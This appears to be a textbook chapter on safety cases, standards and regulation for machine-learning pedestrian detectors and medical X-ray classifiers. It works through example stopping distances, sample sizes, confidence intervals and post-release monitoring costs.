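A *safety case* is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writer divides one claim about the product into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A reviewer can then challenge a particular claim, such as one about the quality of the labels, instead of having to interpret a collection of separate test reports. Borg and colleagues published a safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake described earlier.

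The main claim about the imaginary detector might be that it finds pedestrians early enough for the car to stop, with failures rare enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. The stated operating conditions might be dry city streets with a 50 km/h speed limit, in daylight or under street lighting, with one model of camera in one position.

These conditions determine what the tests have to cover. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of half a second needs about 21 metres to stop. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1 metre tall is 48 pixels high in the image at that distance. A test set that ignores pedestrians below 40 pixels would include this child. On a wet road, where the car may brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 31 metres to stop, and a child at that distance is 32 pixels high. The same test set provides no evidence about whether the system detects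 a child that small, so the carmaker must either exclude wet roads or pay for labels on smaller pedestrians.

The rest of the safety case could look like this, with invented results:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Known gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The labels include nearly every pedestrian | A second team searched 500 images without seeing the boxes and found five people without one | Both teams may have overlooked people in dark clothes |
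| The detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians at stopping distance | No miss in 3,000 independent encounters, drawn at random from recorded drives | All the drives took place in two cities |
| It also detects wheelchair users reliably | No miss in 60 encounters | 60 encounters only support a miss rate below 5% |
| The brake reacts to the boxes in time | 200 runs at a dummy on a test track | The dummy always crossed at walking pace |

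A carmaker can close some gaps in its testing by narrowing the operating conditions. It can switch the function off in rain, because a car can detect rain, but it cannot promise that its cars will never encounter a wheelchair user. To support a claim of the same miss rate for wheelchair users as for everyone else, it would need 3,000 encounters with them instead of 60. Otherwise another part of the car, such as a radar, has to compensate, and the carmaker needs evidence that it does.

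The writer of a safety case also chooses the evidence, usually on behalf of the company that wants to sell the product. A reviewer should therefore ask how many versions of the network the developers tried on the test set, which tests failed, and whether anyone changed the labelling guide after seeing the results. A regulator may not receive the full argument. *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, proposes a summary for the regulator because the complete safety cases may be impractical to scrutinise. Such a summary is useful only if the regulator can demand the data behind any claim in it.

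### From code reviews to arguments about data

Salay and colleagues examined ISO 26262, a standard for road-vehicle electronics that covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation and how well the driver could control it. The combined rating runs from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development and testing. For software, the required work includes inspecting the code and measuring how much of it the tests run.

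*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) describes six workshops where Swedish vehicle engineers and researchers discussed how to apply such rules to neural networks. The participants could not say what complete test coverage would mean for a network, or which measure of accuracy its specification should use. They also asked whether a misclassification could count as a hardware failure, for which ISO 26262 has numerical targets.

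Hardware failure targets would fit neural networks badly. The strictest target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, while a detector that is wrong on one image in 10,000 makes a misprediction about every 17 minutes, as calculated earlier. Most mispredictions would harm nobody, but they can recur under the same conditions, whereas a worn-out chip fails at an unpredictable moment. For example, a detector that cannot recognise wheelchairs may fail every time one appears.

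In 2017 the researchers also surveyed 49 people who worked on safety-critical systems, 20 of them in the car industry. Only ten thought their organisations were well prepared to use machine learning. The respondents rated simulated tests the most promising of five kinds of solution and statistical methods the least, although a claim about a failure rate needs statistics. Most respondents came from the researchers' network and online groups, so the survey is a weak guide to the industry as a whole.

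Workshop participants paid particular attention to a *safety cage*, a separate program that checks whether each input resembles the training data and, if not, switches to simpler software without machine learning. The cage could help when dust covers the lens, but a wheelchair user on an ordinary street may not look unusual enough to trigger it.

Standards bodies have since added documents that cover more of the problem:

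| Standard | Subject | What it requires of testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 (2011, revised 2018) | Malfunctioning electronics and software | Test against the requirements, inspect the code and measure coverage, with more rigour for more dangerous functions |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera blinded by glare | Test known dangerous conditions, search for unknown ones, and meet an acceptance target that the developer sets and justifies |
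| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI components in road vehicles | Specify and check the training and test data, including the labels, and argue from the results that the remaining errors are acceptable |
| UL 4600 (2020) | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | Support a safety case for the whole product, submit it to independent assessment, and keep measuring after release |

Under ISO 21448, a missed pedestrian can count as a hazard even if all the code ran correctly. ISO/PAS 8800 makes the labels part of the safety argument, so a reviewer can reject a good test result because the labels were poor. The Swedish engineers asked how much coverage is sufficient, but neither document specifies a number, so the developer has to propose an answer and defend it.

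### The UN rules and US federal policy

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two legal versions, one of which, UN Regulation No. 185, binds the countries that apply it. It falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. The other version is a non-binding template under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

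Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation would take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them objected. The agreement has 62 parties, so 13 objections would block it. That looks unlikely, since every country that took part in the vote supported it. A UN official expects it to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

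A manufacturer will have to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must describe the operating conditions, submit a safety case, show that its simulations are credible and monitor its vehicles after release. The draft for the 1998 agreement set no numerical performance requirements, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. Japan's representative told the forum that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

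Even the human benchmark could differ between manufacturers. Under proposed guidance on the UN regulation, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, each manufacturer would explain how it determines the level of a competent and careful driver. Members of the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so if one authority accepts a weak safety case, the car can be sold in the other countries without further checks.

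The new rules apply only to systems that can do all the driving in their stated conditions. They would cover the pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi but not the one in the automatic emergency braking system of a car with a human driver. Those braking systems come under UN Regulation No. 152, which includes test runs at a pedestrian dummy. These runs are easy to judge because the car either hits the dummy or doesn't, but they cover very few of the scenes that a detector will encounter.

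*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complained that the tests listed in the draft mainly concerned other vehicles and did not sufficiently cover pedestrians and cyclists in cities. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026 that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

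The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective, so a rule requiring a persuasive argument does not fit easily into that system. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on the UN draft, partly to inform possible US action. The agency has also announced plans to update its guidance on safety cases and remote operations, according to the law firm Venable's newsletter, *The On-Ramp* (2026).

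The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to write a safety case for each automated driving system. An early draft would also have required them to submit it to NHTSA but let them certify for themselves that it was sufficient, Smart Cities Dive reported. By June 2026, the responsible House committee had passed a separate vehicle-safety bill without major provisions on automated vehicles, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

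### Approving software that reads medical images

The X-ray classifier needs a different kind of approval because the FDA regulates software that interprets medical images under its rules for devices. The FDA's January 2026 revision of its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions did not change this, according to Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe how they established the reference standard, including who read the images and how the readers settled disagreements. It also recommends testing on data independent of the development data, and reporting results for subgroups such as age, sex and race. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed completing it as a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize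 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Its recommendations would not be binding even once it is final.

A reviewer can follow this advice and still receive subgroup results too imprecise to use. Suppose the X-ray classifier detects 90% of 385 collapsed lungs, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If only 38 of those patients had their X-rays taken with portable machines, the margin for that group is between 9 and 10 points, so a measured sensitivity of 90% could mean a true sensitivity of about 80%. To measure five separate groups as precisely as the whole set, the manufacturer would need about 1,925 true cases.

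Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes each intended change, how the manufacturer will make and test it, and its possible risks. If the maker of the X-ray classifier plans to retrain it every three months, a new enriched test set of 770 films would take 77 reader-hours and cost about $11,550 each time, or $46,200 a year. Reusing the same films would save most of this money but make the results less reliable each time, so a reviewer should check that the plan includes new test films as well as a pass mark.

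In the EU, software that provides information for diagnosis generally needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation that governments authorise to assess products. The Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to support its claims with clinical evidence and to keep collecting data after the sale. The amount of evidence required depends on the device and its risks, and the regulation sets no minimum sensitivity for a collapsed-lung classifier.

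The EU AI Act adds duties for medical AI that it classes as high-risk. Test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The system must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which the manufacturer must declare. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The AI Act leaves vehicles to existing type-approval laws, so its high-risk duties do not apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector. But the European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

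A product can be approved without any published evidence for a hospital to read. Antonissen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 products certified for sale in Europe. By 2023, 66% had at least one paper, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. Only 31% had published evidence on more than technical performance and diagnostic accuracy, such as effects on doctors' decisions or patients' health. The 34% without a paper may have passed good tests that the notified body saw, but a hospital cannot check unpublished tests. It should ask the manufacturer for them before buying, or test the product on its own films.

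### Fixed limits or argued judgement

The rules for cars and medical devices mostly specify which documents a manufacturer must produce and which subjects those documents must cover. They largely leave the manufacturer and the reviewer to decide the acceptable failure rate, the amount of test data and the acceptable share of wrong labels. A company can therefore follow every required step and still present too little evidence.

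With fixed limits, reviewers could reject weak evidence more easily and compare products, and manufacturers would find it harder to explain away bad results. Britain's law commissions considered three options for a legal standard for self-driving cars: a competent and careful driver, a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, and something safer than the average driver. The Scottish Law Commission also records the views that all three were too low and that standards must be measurable. The third option is the easiest to compare with accident statistics, but Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures show that proof could still take a long time.

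A single numerical target can also encourage the wrong work. If a regulator required a detector to find 99% of pedestrians, a carmaker could meet the target by leaving small or half-hidden people out of the test set. An average over all pedestrians would also hide a fault that affects only wheelchair users. With argued judgement, a reviewer can object to both problems and address a new hazard before anyone has written a rule for it. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the UN draft's focus on performance rather than prescriptive requirements.

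The quality of an argued judgement depends on the reviewer. One reviewer may reject a claim that another accepts, and an official who knows little about neural networks may be impressed by a long document. Numerical limits are therefore worth setting wherever a test of reasonable size can check them, as long as the rule also specifies the reference standard and how to choose test cases. Claims about very rare failures still have to be argued from several kinds of evidence.

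The limit should apply to the lower end of the confidence interval as well as the measured result. Suppose a hospital requires evidence that sensitivity is at least 85%. A classifier that finds 90% of 385 collapsed lungs passes, because the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 87%. One that finds 90% of 100 fails, because the lower end is about 84%. If the hospital looked only at the measured 90%, it would accept both, and the manufacturer would have no reason to pay for the larger test.

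### Monitoring after release

Testing before release cannot cover every rare situation or every later change in patients, streets and equipment. The UN rules therefore require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles and report safety problems. HORIBA MIRA describes monitoring as a way to check the assumptions in the safety case. For example, if the safety case assumes that the car rarely meets pedestrians outside crosswalks, the manufacturer can count those encounters.

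The FDA is moving in a similar direction. Its commissioner has called for less regulation of AI before sale and stressed monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI. But postponing a difficult measurement until after release doesn't make it easier, because images from routine use come without labels.

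Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, 100 of which show a collapsed lung. The classifier flags 90 of these and 495 that do not show one. Radiologists can check the flagged X-rays and count the false alarms, but the ten missed cases are among the 9,415 unflagged X-rays. Rereading 500 of those, at six minutes of radiologist time each, would cost $7,500 and find an average of about 0.5 missed cases. If the classifier's sensitivity fell to 70%, the same check would find an average of 1.6 missed cases and have a one in five chance of finding none.

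An easier way to label the films is to have radiologists, who read them anyway, record their opinion of each one before they see the classifier's answer, so that it can't sway them. The hospital can then send the films on which the radiologist and the classifier disagree to a second reader. This reveals many of the classifier's misses, but not the ones that the first radiologist also missed.

Cars produce far too many images for people to label them all. A thousand cars, each driving two hours a day and recording 10 images a second, produce 72 million images a day. At 53 cents an image for drawing boxes, labeling one day's images would cost about $38 million. The carmaker can instead save the recordings in which a driver braked although the detector had found nobody, or in which the camera and radar disagreed. These are good places to look for faults, but if the detector and radar both miss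 a pedestrian who steps back before the driver needs to brake, nothing marks the recording for review. People therefore still have to label randomly chosen encounters to estimate the miss rate.

Before release, the carmaker and the reviewer should agree on what result will trigger action. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group has left system updates, thresholds and the practical side of monitoring for later work. The claim in the safety case for the imaginary detector is fewer than one miss in 1,000 encounters. Suppose people label 1,000 randomly chosen encounters each month. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, five or more misses would occur in only about one month in 270, so five would be strong grounds for switching the function off. Switching it off at three misses would catch a worse detector sooner but would also raise a false alarm in about 8% of months.
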